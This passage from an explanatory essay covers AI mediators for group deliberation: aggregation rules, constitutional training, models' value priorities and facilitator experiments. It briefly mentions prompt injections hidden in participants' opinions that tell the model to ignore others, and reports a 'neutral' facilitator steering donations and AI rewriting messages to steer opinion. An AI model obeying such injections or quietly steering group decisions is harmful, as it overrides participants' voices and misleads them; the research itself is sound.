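| Student | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Shopkeeper | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Woman with her father at home | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Care worker | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum (picks A) | 31 | 30 | 25 |
| Minimum (picks C) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Product (picks B) | 2,187 | 6,174 | 3,125 |

The sum rule picks the statement with the highest total score. An extra point counts the same whoever gives it, so three residents' enthusiasm outweighs the care worker's strong objection.

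The minimum rule compares only the lowest rating that each statement receives. It picks C, which nobody likes much and nobody hates.

The product rule multiplies the ratings, so proportional changes matter more than the number of points gained or lost. Moving from A to B triples the care worker's rating and doubles the woman's. The three bus supporters' ratings each drop from 9 to 7, which multiplies the product by about 0.47. Together, these changes make B's product nearly three times A's.

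A majority comparison, such as the Schulze method, uses only each resident's ranking of the statements. Statement A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so it wins. A would still win if the care worker's rating of it fell to zero.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, treat the sum, product and minimum rules as members of one family of "social welfare functions", which turn individual ratings into a score for the group. If the ratings are u₁ to uₙ, the score is

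W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α measures how much the designer objects to inequality. When α is 0 the score is the ordinary average, which ranks statements in the same way as the sum. As α approaches 1 the formula gives the same ranking as the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. With the ratings in the table, A wins while α is below about 0.2, B wins from there to about 3, and C wins above that. Nothing the residents wrote tells the designer which value to use.

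### What one wrong prediction can do

Now suppose the predictor predicts that the care worker would rate the bland statement, C, at 5, but she finds it evasive and would rate it 2. The lowest true ratings are 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the minimum rule should pick B, but this one error makes it pick C.

The mistake leaves everyone worse off. The care worker gets C, which she rates at 2, instead of B, which she rates at 3, and the other four also prefer B to C. The error would not have changed the choice under any of the other rules.

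The minimum rule is meant to protect whoever is least satisfied, but it depends entirely on the system's estimate of that person's view. This problem gets worse as groups grow, because the lowest of a thousand predictions for a statement is quite likely to be a mistake. In a sum, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, unless the predictor is consistently wrong about one group. Even so, a small error could change the sum rule's choice in this example, since A leads B by only one point.

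### Whom the minimum rule protects

Bakker and colleagues also call the minimum rule "Rawlsian", after Rawls's priority for the worst off. The resemblance is loose, because the rule protects the person who likes a statement least, and that person may be doing well in life. If a draft proposed a small tax rise to pay for both services, the shopkeeper might rate it 1, while the pensioner, who lives alone on a low income, might rate it 7. The minimum rule would give priority to the shopkeeper's objection even though the pensioner is in greater need.

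The hundred people who receive care or are waiting for it gave no ratings, so no rule for combining the five ratings can include them. A designer could give more weight to the ratings of people in greater need, but would first have to decide who those people are. It seems better to use the rule only for choosing the wording and to report the effects on the worst off separately.

A better argument for the minimum rule doesn't depend on anyone being poor. Blair and Larson favour the rule for single statements because everyone should be able to accept a text that claims to express a consensus. If a statement begins "We believe" and goes on to say something the care worker rates at 1, she has a fair complaint. But the rule can select a statement that satisfies her by saying almost nothing, as C does, and critics of consensus already suspect mediators of producing such statements.

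### What happened when researchers varied the rule

The choice between rules made no reliable difference in the one experiment that tested it directly, although the table makes it look very important. Bakker and colleagues built the predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Across training and testing, they recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of four or five, participants discussed questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system generated 16 candidate statements, predicted how much each participant would agree with each one, and chose a statement using a welfare function instead of an election.

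One test used the sum, product and minimum rules to choose statements for the same groups, and participants rated the results. The researchers expected each rule's statements to do best on that rule's own measure. For example, the lowest rating in a group should have been highest for the minimum rule's statements. None of the three rules clearly met this expectation, and the only comparison that clearly differed from chance contradicted it, because the lowest ratings were higher for the sum rule's statements than for the minimum rule's.

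Bakker and colleagues think that the sum rule was already winning over the most reluctant participants, so all three rules had much the same effect. The worked example suggests two other possible reasons. If the 16 candidates were all similar compromises, the choice of rule would have made little difference. And if the predictions contained errors, those errors would have worsened the minimum rule's choices most.

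Selecting among candidate statements helped, whichever rule the system used. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 40.8% of rounds when the system used the sum rule, compared with 31.9% when the same language model skipped the selection step. Including people's opinions also mattered. Those whose opinions the system silently left out agreed with the statement about half a point less than the others did, on a seven-point scale.

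The result is a reason to expect little from changing the rule alone, at least in small groups with fairly similar candidates. The rules must still pick different winners when the candidates differ as much as A, B and C do. A town can check whether the choice of rule matters by applying all four to the same predictions, which takes a computer almost no time. If all four pick the same draft, the residents can postpone the argument about rules. If they don't, the mediator could show the residents each winner and explain why it won.

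### Strength of feeling and exaggeration

All three welfare functions assume that a 7 from the student means the same as a 7 from the shopkeeper. Tessler and colleagues question this assumption, which is one reason they prefer rankings. Some people give high ratings freely while others rarely do, and nobody can measure whether two people's sevens express equally strong feelings.

Their other reason is that participants can gain by exaggerating their ratings. In the table, the woman could make B win under the sum rule by claiming to rate it 8 instead of 6. Under the minimum rule, the pensioner could give both B and C a zero. A would then win with the highest minimum, 1, and a member of the majority would get their way under a rule that people chose to protect dissenters. The product rule is equally vulnerable, because a single zero reduces a statement's score to zero.

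Rankings leave less room for this, because the woman has one vote for B against A however strongly she says she prefers it. But in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, every ranked voting rule except a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter who ranks them insincerely. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such opportunities arise and how easily a resident could spot one.

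In the simulated election, people write opinions, and the predictor infers their rankings or scores, so anyone who wants extra influence has to get it through their writing. The shopkeeper could pretend to want all home care abolished, hoping the compromise would end up closer to his real view. He might also gain influence without trying. Bakker and colleagues warn that participants may judge a statement by its quality rather than by whether they agree with it, which could favour confident writers. Fish and colleagues warn of "prompt injections", in which a participant hides instructions to the language model inside an opinion, perhaps telling it to ignore everyone else. The later rounds of ranking and critique give the other residents a chance to notice the result.

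Rankings also leave out information that matters to justice. The pensioner needs the bus to reach the clinic and the shopkeeper never takes it, but a ranking of A over B counts the same from either of them. To account for need, a designer could ask each resident a factual question about how the options would affect her. She could exaggerate here too, but the others could check her answer more easily than a claim about how strongly she feels.

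### Giving minorities a veto

Using rankings instead of ratings gives the majority more power. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method will readily override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. Minority opinions did influence the winning statements on average in the Habermas Machine's trials, but that doesn't guarantee they will in any future group.

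They add that the protection against vote-splitting can backfire. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method then treats the contest as one neutral statement against one insulting statement, so the insulting statement wins if 51% of participants prefer it.

Their alternative is the "proportional veto core", an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the candidate statements to it. That share must be greater than 100% minus the group's share of the participants. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

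With the three candidates in the table, only B is in the core. The woman and the care worker are 40% of the residents, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. They both prefer B and C, which are 67% of the candidates, to A, so they can block A. The other four residents besides the care worker are 80% of the residents, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than 20% of the candidates to it. They all prefer B, which is 33% of the candidates, to C, so they can block C. No group is large enough to block B.

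The veto depends heavily on which candidates the language model writes. If ten of the twelve candidates were versions of A, the woman and the care worker would clearly prefer only the other two candidates to those versions, so they could no longer block the version of A they disliked least. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of candidates. One option is to repeatedly pick a participant at random and ask the model to write a statement from that person's perspective. A view that 40% of residents hold would then shape about 40% of the candidates.

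Researchers tested several rules on simulated populations of 100 voters and 100 statements, giving each rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The Schulze method and a simple count of first choices could both pick statements well outside the core of the whole population. A rule designed to find the core did so reliably, or came close. The language model GPT-5 mini wrote the statements and played the voters, so real residents might rank the statements differently.

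Blair and Larson go further and apply fairness while the system is writing the statement. They represent each participant with a language model prompted with her opinion. A search procedure takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to a possible wording, and looks for the wording for which that probability is highest. This is the minimum rule applied to probabilities instead of ratings. In their tests, the least satisfied participant was more satisfied than with the Habermas Machine's method, but a language model judged the satisfaction. It is also doubtful that a sentence is acceptable to the care worker just because a model imitating her might write it.

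They also propose a lottery between possible statements, with odds that maximise the product of the participants' expected scores. They prove that no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choosing. The lottery is therefore fair before the draw, but that may be little comfort to the care worker if the draw produces A. A council might also reasonably ask why it should act on a recommendation chosen by lottery.

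### A set of statements in place of one

Much of the trouble comes from requiring a single text. Generative social choice, a method from Fish and colleagues, instead produces a short list, or "slate", of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants. The statements may contradict one another.

Their test of proportional representation, called "balanced justified representation", requires that a group large enough and united enough to deserve a statement not go without one. For a slate of k statements and n people, it must be possible to assign each person to one statement so that every statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down. The slate fails if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below it.

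Suppose the five residents get a slate of three statements, all versions of A, so that n/k is about 1.7. The woman and the care worker would both give 9 to a statement that moved the evening money to home care, but they rate their assigned statements at 3 and 1. Two people are more than 1.7, so the slate fails. With a slate of two, n/k is 2.5, so the pair is too small to claim a statement and two versions of A can pass. The length of the slate determines how large a minority must be before it has any guarantee, so a town should not leave that choice to the supplier.

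To build the slate, the system looks for a group of n/k people and a statement that leaves the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats the search with everyone else. This applies the minimum rule only within groups whose members already largely agree, where it is less likely to produce a platitude.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate always passes their test against every statement anyone could write. The proof assumes that the language model can perfectly predict any person's rating of any statement and write the best possible statement for any group. It also assumes at first that the model can take in everyone's opinions at once. If the model can handle only a limited fraction of them, no practical procedure can guarantee success for every conceivable pattern of opinion. But if opinions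 have some structure, for instance because they vary along a few dimensions, random samples make success very likely, and the samples need not grow with the population.

In a pilot in August 2024, their system produced five statements on abortion policy from the opinions of 100 US residents. The researchers then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate the statements, and matched 20 people to each one so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, 78 said the same, so the more elaborate procedure added only a little in this case. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for neglected groups. By the test's definition of preference, the largest group that would have preferred a statement from GPT-4o's slate to the system's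 had five members, while the largest group that would have preferred the reverse had nine. Both groups were smaller than the 20 people needed to count as a failure.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel to the first paper, works out how much the guarantee weakens because real models make mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, a group may get statements that its members rate up to 2β points below what it could otherwise claim. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best statement would, a group must be 25% larger to have a claim. The paper also proves that no other procedure could guarantee a smaller loss from errors in the predicted ratings.

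The value of β has to cover the system's largest possible error about any participant, so one badly predicted person can make the guarantee meaningless for the whole group. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, and the system is never wrong by more than one point about four of the residents but can be wrong by three about the care worker. Then β is 3, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of six points on a scale where the largest possible gap is five. The slate might still be good in practice. In simulations, Boehmer and colleagues found that their procedures did much better than the worst case.

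This version also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so each opinion gets text in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with an equally long statement for each opinion would suggest an even split. Under this rule, the nine people get nine-tenths of the text. In a hundred-word slate the dissenter gets ten words, so a town that wants to guarantee minorities a minimum amount of text would need a different rule.

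The researchers tried the method on comments from a public consultation about improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o predicted how the 41 people in the data would rate their assigned statements on a six-point scale. The predicted ratings averaged 3.54, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the slate from a single prompt. The researchers used one set of instructions to build the slate and another to judge it, and the two sets of predicted ratings agreed only weakly.

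A slate suits the bus decision quite well, because the council makes the final decision and can learn from the slate which views exist and how common they are. It is less useful to a group that must act on its own conclusion, because the members still have to work out a compromise.

Fish and colleagues also propose a safeguard that doesn't rely on the predictor. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no neglected group. The care worker could then put a sentence in her own English on the ballot. If she and the woman both rated it highly and rated the statements assigned to them lower, their two votes would be enough to reject a slate of three.

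## Writing the principles into a model's instructions and training

An aggregation rule chooses among drafts that a language model has already written. Designers can also try to influence how the model writes those drafts. They can state the principles in the instructions that the model receives with every request, or they can train the model on them.

### Instructions and constitutional training

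Instructions are text that a system's operator places ahead of what participants write. They are easy to change, and a town can publish them. Private users write them too. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University describes giving chatbots a standing instruction to say what is accurate rather than what he wants to hear, and reports that it changes their answers. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment on group decisions in which researchers instructed an AI facilitator to make sure everyone was heard and to track pros and cons.

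Training changes the model itself, so the principles can influence its answers even when the instructions don't mention them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the original method, constitutional AI, which has two stages:

1. The model answers requests that tempt it to do harm, criticises its own answers by the written principles, and rewrites them. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers.
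2. The newly trained model writes pairs of answers. Another model judges which of the two better fits a principle picked at random from the list, and developers use these judgements to train the first model further.

A developer could train a mediator in the same way. The model would draft a statement about the bus, criticise the draft for leaving out the waiting list, and rewrite it. After training on enough examples about other topics, the model should mention absent people without a reminder.

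Developers have since added to the method. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained a model on documents that described its principles in many settings. They then had it write answers with the principles included in the request, and trained it on those answers with the principles removed, so that it would learn to apply them without being given them. Finally, another model scored its new answers against the principles, and the researchers trained it to produce high-scoring answers more often. For *Thomson* (2026), human experts edited answers to fit a "Public AI Constitution", and the developers trained the model to favour the edited versions over the originals.

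The principles need not come from a company, as the constitution written by a thousand Americans showed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) mentions Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers drew its principles from Swiss constitutional values. Few towns could afford to train their own model, so most will have to rely on instructions.

It is unclear how much it helps to teach a model the reasons for its principles. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that the best results came from teaching the model to explain its choices. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with and without reasons, though they used a small model. They also found that later training can weaken the principles if it rewards the opposite behaviour.

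According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles, whereas the current one relies more on judgement in each situation. Relying on judgement probably works better in cases nobody foresaw. But a resident who suspects the mediator of unfairness can compare a transcript with a rule, and has no similar way to check the model's judgement.

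### What "give fair weight to every view" leaves open

Instructions are often very general. One prompt in *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), which tests AI systems on civic tasks, reads "Be safe, ethical, and civic-minded." Another calls for a fair compromise that preserves the other stakeholders' core concerns and includes concrete safeguards. The second prompt gives an outsider more to check, but it still leaves the model to determine what is fair.

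All five residents would probably accept the instruction "give fair weight to every view", but the model can't follow it without a definition of "view". Suppose again that three residents want to keep every bus and two want to move the evening bus money to home care. If a view is a position, there are two, and the case for home care gets 50 words of a hundred-word statement. If each person counts separately, it gets 40. If a view is a reason, there are three (people need the bus, care costs tend to grow, and forty people are waiting for care), and home care gets 33 words because only the last reason supports it.

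"Weight" is just as open to interpretation. A draft could give both sides the same number of words but describe one side's "evidence" and the other's "concerns". It's also unclear whether "every view" includes the views of people who aren't taking part in the deliberation.

Suppose the town has decided that minority views should get a guaranteed minimum. A more exact instruction might then read:

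1. Begin with the council's question and the number of participants who support each option.
2. Give each option that anyone supports two sentences, one for its supporters' main reason and one for the main objection. Put the options in random order, and say that the order is random.
3. Under the heading "People not at the meeting", state how each option would affect the sixty people who receive care, the forty who are waiting and the evening passengers. Say whether anyone has consulted them.
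4. Do not add reasons that nobody gave. If participants dispute a figure, report both versions.
5. If someone made a point by telling a story, keep the point and one detail from the story.
6. End with the main question on which the group still disagrees.

A councillor could check most of this by hand against a transcript. But the model still chooses which reason is the main one, and a participant could exploit the second rule by proposing six slightly different timetables, which would get twelve sentences. Giving a lone dissenter's option as much space as the majority's is also a political choice.

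However an instruction is worded, a model's response to it is less predictable than arithmetic. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes software that chooses which arguments to show participants by adding three numbers: a score for the argument itself, one for the arguments it reinforces and one for those it rebuts. Participants can look up each number and see which arguments a different setting would have picked. This method works for choosing among texts that people have already written, but not for writing new ones.

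### The priorities of a model without instructions about values

If the instructions leave these questions open, the model still settles them, possibly in a consistent direction. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in medicine, using the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress.

They assembled 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will, which serves beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Every option has a label for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's labels from the first's gives four differences, written Δ. The researchers then looked for the four weights, w, that best explained a decision-maker's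 choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is how often the decision-maker picks the first option, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Someone who keeps choosing what the patient wants, even when another option would do more good, gets a high weight for autonomy. A last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

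Twelve models judged each case ten times, and 25 US physicians judged each case once. The models' instructions were to act as an experienced physician and recommend one option, with nothing about how to weigh the principles.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians as a group | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
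| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group, but individual physicians' shares ranged from 17% to 81%. Eight models were no further from the group's profile than nearly all individual physicians were. The other four, including GPT 5.2, gave autonomy 13% or less.

The shares look more extreme than the model's actual choices would be. GPT 5.2 has a share of 68% for beneficence and 6% for autonomy, but according to the formulas, it would choose beneficence about 65% of the time if a case set one step of beneficence against one step of autonomy and nothing else was at stake.

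The models' consistency is more worrying for a mediator. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models' explanations still covered, on average, 86% of the principles at stake on the two sides. A mediator could likewise acknowledge every resident's concern and still lean the same way in every town that uses it.

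These priorities can also change when the model is updated, even if the written principles stay the same. When Chandak and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT 5.2's in six cases, and the share for justice fell from 14% to 6%. A town whose supplier updates the model between meetings might get different priorities from the same instructions.

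The exact figures depend on the labels, which are disputable. When physicians labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, the top principle stayed the same for six of the twelve models, and the full order stayed the same for only two. The evidence that models differ in their priorities is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which principle a particular model ranks first.

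Designers of political mediators can use the method but not the results, because each case concerned one patient, whose wishes the researchers stated. A doctor can get definite guidance from respect for autonomy in that setting, but a mediator can't use it to decide which of five conflicting wishes to put first. Designers could adapt the method by asking a model to choose between two accurate drafts repeatedly, on many topics, to see whether it kept favouring the same kind of opening. They would still lack an obvious group to compare the model with, because no profession is trained to weigh citizens' claims the way physicians are trained to treat patients.

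### The charity experiment

Written principles might still improve a live discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with 879 participants in groups of three and $7,200 of real donations.

In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. The first study, with 204 participants, compared three language models with only a minimal instruction. The second, with 675, used one model and gave each group one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator guided by principles.

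The principles described six ways a discussion can fail: little engagement, drifting off topic, uneven participation, agreement without reasons, deadlock between two options, and people giving reasons without responding to one another. Each came with a remedy, such as making room for someone quiet. The facilitator's instructions were to stay silent unless it saw one of these failures, and never to lead, persuade or introduce ideas.

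| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Inequality of turns (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

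Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median group without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Participants had the same information and few conflicting interests, unlike the pensioner and the woman with her father at home.

The facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than with none. If the five residents were dividing the £80,000 for evening buses, that shift would move £4,400, a little over half the cost of one person's daily care for a year. The researchers had not planned the study around separate charities, and with nine charities and two facilitators some differences would appear by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for one this large (p < 0.001).

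Parisi and colleagues think repetition was part of the cause. When a facilitator restated a division that one person had proposed, it could make an unusual figure seem like the natural starting point. This would steer the group without breaching the instructions, since the facilitator would be repeating an idea rather than introducing one. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the summarising facilitator restated proposals more often, while the principles facilitator was associated with the larger shift. The result shows that a facilitator instructed to be neutral can redirect money in a way that nobody chose, but not that the groups without a facilitator made better decisions.

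Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and often praised it for including everyone. The researchers counted 196 comments about the two facilitators that gave this reason, more than gave any other. But participants' numbers of turns were about as unequal as before, and they wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

The name is a little strong if it is based only on counting turns. A quiet person may have good reason to feel included when a facilitator restates her point accurately, even if she writes no more than before. But the ratings participants gave immediately after each round were consistent with the counts, and showed that people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. A town that asked residents only which format they preferred would not learn this.

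The facilitator seems to have interpreted its principles correctly. It diagnosed uneven participation 277 times and chose the matching remedy, an invitation to quieter members, in 251 of those cases. But it diagnosed about 1,680 failures of all kinds and, at roughly four messages per discussion, can have sent only about 900 messages, so many of the remedies probably never reached the group. Its instructions also told it to stay silent when in doubt, which may have weakened the rule about quieter members.

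The study had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a person would have done better. Five minutes is also very short for a public question. The study's principles concerned failures of conversation. An equal chance to speak is part of justice, but the instructions didn't mention who would bear the burdens of a decision or whose needs were greatest.

### Rules about when to speak

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that the conditions attached to a rule matter as much as the rule. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) wrote separate instructions for facilitating a policy discussion, a negotiation and the choice of a charity, and used them with 144 groups of three. They then used language models to develop a single list of 53 rules from the transcripts and the participants' feedback, adopting a new version whenever a judge model rated its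 messages higher.

About half of the researchers' own instructions remained in some form, but only ten remained word for word. Most of the gains came from stating when an instruction applied. For example, a vague request not to disrupt the group became rules to stay silent during rapid exchanges and to wait after one participant had asked another a question.

In live discussions with 154 new groups, the facilitator with the learned rules wrote 29% fewer words than the earlier facilitators had. Participants rated friction and anger at 1.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.60 in the earlier groups, and felt about as heard as the earlier participants had. A smaller share of groups reached a valid agreement in the negotiation (77% against 85%), though this difference could be due to chance. The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between them may explain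 some of the results.

The learned rules make the facilitator easier to hold accountable, because it cites the rules behind each decision and anyone can read them. But the rules came from the preferences of participants and a judge model, and a facilitator following them sometimes accepts a quick agreement that the judge would have questioned. If all five residents happily agreed on thirty-six-minute visits, a facilitator that had learned to avoid friction might have no reason to ask about the sixty people at home.

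### A chatbot built to disagree

Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built CivicChats to help voters think about ballot measures. It deliberately creates some friction because ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users. The paper, *CivicChats*, describes three modes. If the bus question were on the ballot, the question-and-answer mode would explain both options to the pensioner without favouring either. The argumentative mode would present the strongest case for home care, and the reflective mode would ask what her opinion depends on and what would change it.

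The team requires the chatbot to be evenhanded when it answers questions. In the other modes it acts as an opponent and can't be evenhanded, so it has to be open about disagreeing and avoid manipulative language. A separate model checks whole conversations against lists of such requirements. The team says instructions can produce this behaviour but are "often fragile", and is looking for training methods that would make the behaviour dependable.

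Good behaviour by the chatbot doesn't prove that voters benefit. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes an ongoing study that compares the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. The study tests how well people understand a ballot measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their positions. The team plans to test them again after a month and has not yet published results.

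If the argumentative mode does change minds, it could also influence a town's decision. Suppose that 600 of a thousand residents want to keep the buses and 400 want to fund care, and that the chatbot persuades a third of each side to switch. Two hundred people would leave the majority and about 133 would join it, so the margin would shrink from 200 votes to about 67. The smaller side would gain even though the chatbot followed the same rule with every resident.

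## Testing for benefit and for equal treatment

A mediator can apply the same rule to every resident and still change which side wins, as the argumentative chatbot might. Testing whether it does any good and treats people equally therefore requires comparing groups that use it with groups that don't, because its instructions alone won't show either.

### What to measure for each principle

Testing for beneficence means looking for an improvement, so the tester needs a comparison, such as groups that discuss the same question on their own or with a human mediator. The tester also has to choose an improvement worth having. For example, the shopkeeper might become better at explaining the care worker's position, the others might learn a fact that only one person knew, or the group statement might describe the effects on people at home more accurately.

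A test of justice compares how the mediator treats different participants. The tester checks whether the mediator reports the care worker's point as fully as the shopkeeper's, predicts her preferences as accurately, and gives her as much influence on the text as the town's chosen rule allows.

When testing for either principle, it helps to separate outcomes (what people know, believe and decide afterwards), process (what the mediator and participants do along the way) and impressions (what participants say about it). Impressions are the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread, as participants' liking for the facilitators showed in the charity study by Parisi and colleagues. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, groups rated AI facilitators higher than human ones at drawing out information (by 0.41 points out of five) and at summarising (by 0.59), but rated the task and their own group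 about the same with either kind of facilitator. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), critics of the Habermas Machine want participants to be able to trace and contest how the system has represented them, as well as endorse the result.

### The Habermas Machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round the group saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

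Length might explain part of this, since the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105. But participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

The human mediators were not professionals, and they had no critique round. The missing round matters because critiques considerably improved the machine's statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether people favoured the revision just because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements, and groups ranked the statements that used critiques higher.

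A human mediator who could read the critiques might have improved as much as the machine did, so nobody knows which would have won. The comparison does show that the machine can write a first draft at least as acceptable as a trained amateur's, in seconds instead of minutes. That would benefit a town that can't afford a professional mediator.

### When convergence is a benefit

Participants' opinions also moved closer together. Before and after the session, they rated their agreement with a position on each question, and the researchers calculated the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. The five residents, split three to two over the buses, would score 20 points. A four-to-one split would score 60, and a unanimous group would score 100.

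The score rose by about eight points on average. One person switching to the majority side raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly the same as if one person had switched in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Seeing other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself. In a control experiment, 372 participants rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. The participants didn't talk to each other, so this comparison is narrower than the phrase "unmediated exchange" suggests. Five residents talking face to face might have converged without an AI. The procedure may also matter more than the AI, since opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

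It is hard to tell whether convergence benefited these groups. If the woman who looks after her father joins the three people who want to keep the buses, the score rises from 20 to 60. It would also reach 60 if the student and the shopkeeper switched to home care instead. The score is the same whether people learned something, misread the budget or got tired of arguing.

Opinions moved towards the initial majority in 29% to 32% of rounds and towards the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers checked whether people had moved because they read too many statements favouring the majority, and found no link between the statements a group saw and how far its members moved. Participants also gave their ratings in private, which reduces the pressure to give in. This gives good reason to doubt the most worrying explanations, biased statements and social pressure, but it doesn't show that people changed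 their minds for sound reasons.

The same doubt applies to a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held with 200 people who mirrored the UK population. The results were similar to those of the earlier trials, though the same team ran both. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction. Support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier to claim asylum, from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of prisoners, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

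These shifts may have happened because people thought harder, or because the machine steered them. The researchers found no sign that a lean in the statements predicted the shifts, but every group in the assembly used the machine, so we don't know where opinion would have gone without it. Even a small lean is worth checking for. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models what happens when a biased AI system rewrites the messages people send each other. In the model, people respond to the altered messages, the system alters their responses too, and the bias grows as the exchange continues.

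A tester can partly separate good convergence from bad by asking people who changed their minds which reason persuaded them, looking for that reason in the transcript, and asking the same people again some weeks later.

### Better conversations without changed minds

A mediator can also do good without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment that paired each of 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant that occasionally offered three rewordings of a message they were about to send. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged that the other view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. Senders could use a rewording, edit it or keep the original, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

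Most of the benefit went to the people who received the messages. In chats with at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case. This gain was about 6 points in chats that ran to full length, though only 44% of participants were in one. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more respectful of opponents. Neither group changed its views on gun laws more than people in ordinary chats did.

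This is a clearer benefit than convergence, because it doesn't depend on opinion having moved in the right direction. But it is small, and Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that it lasted when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

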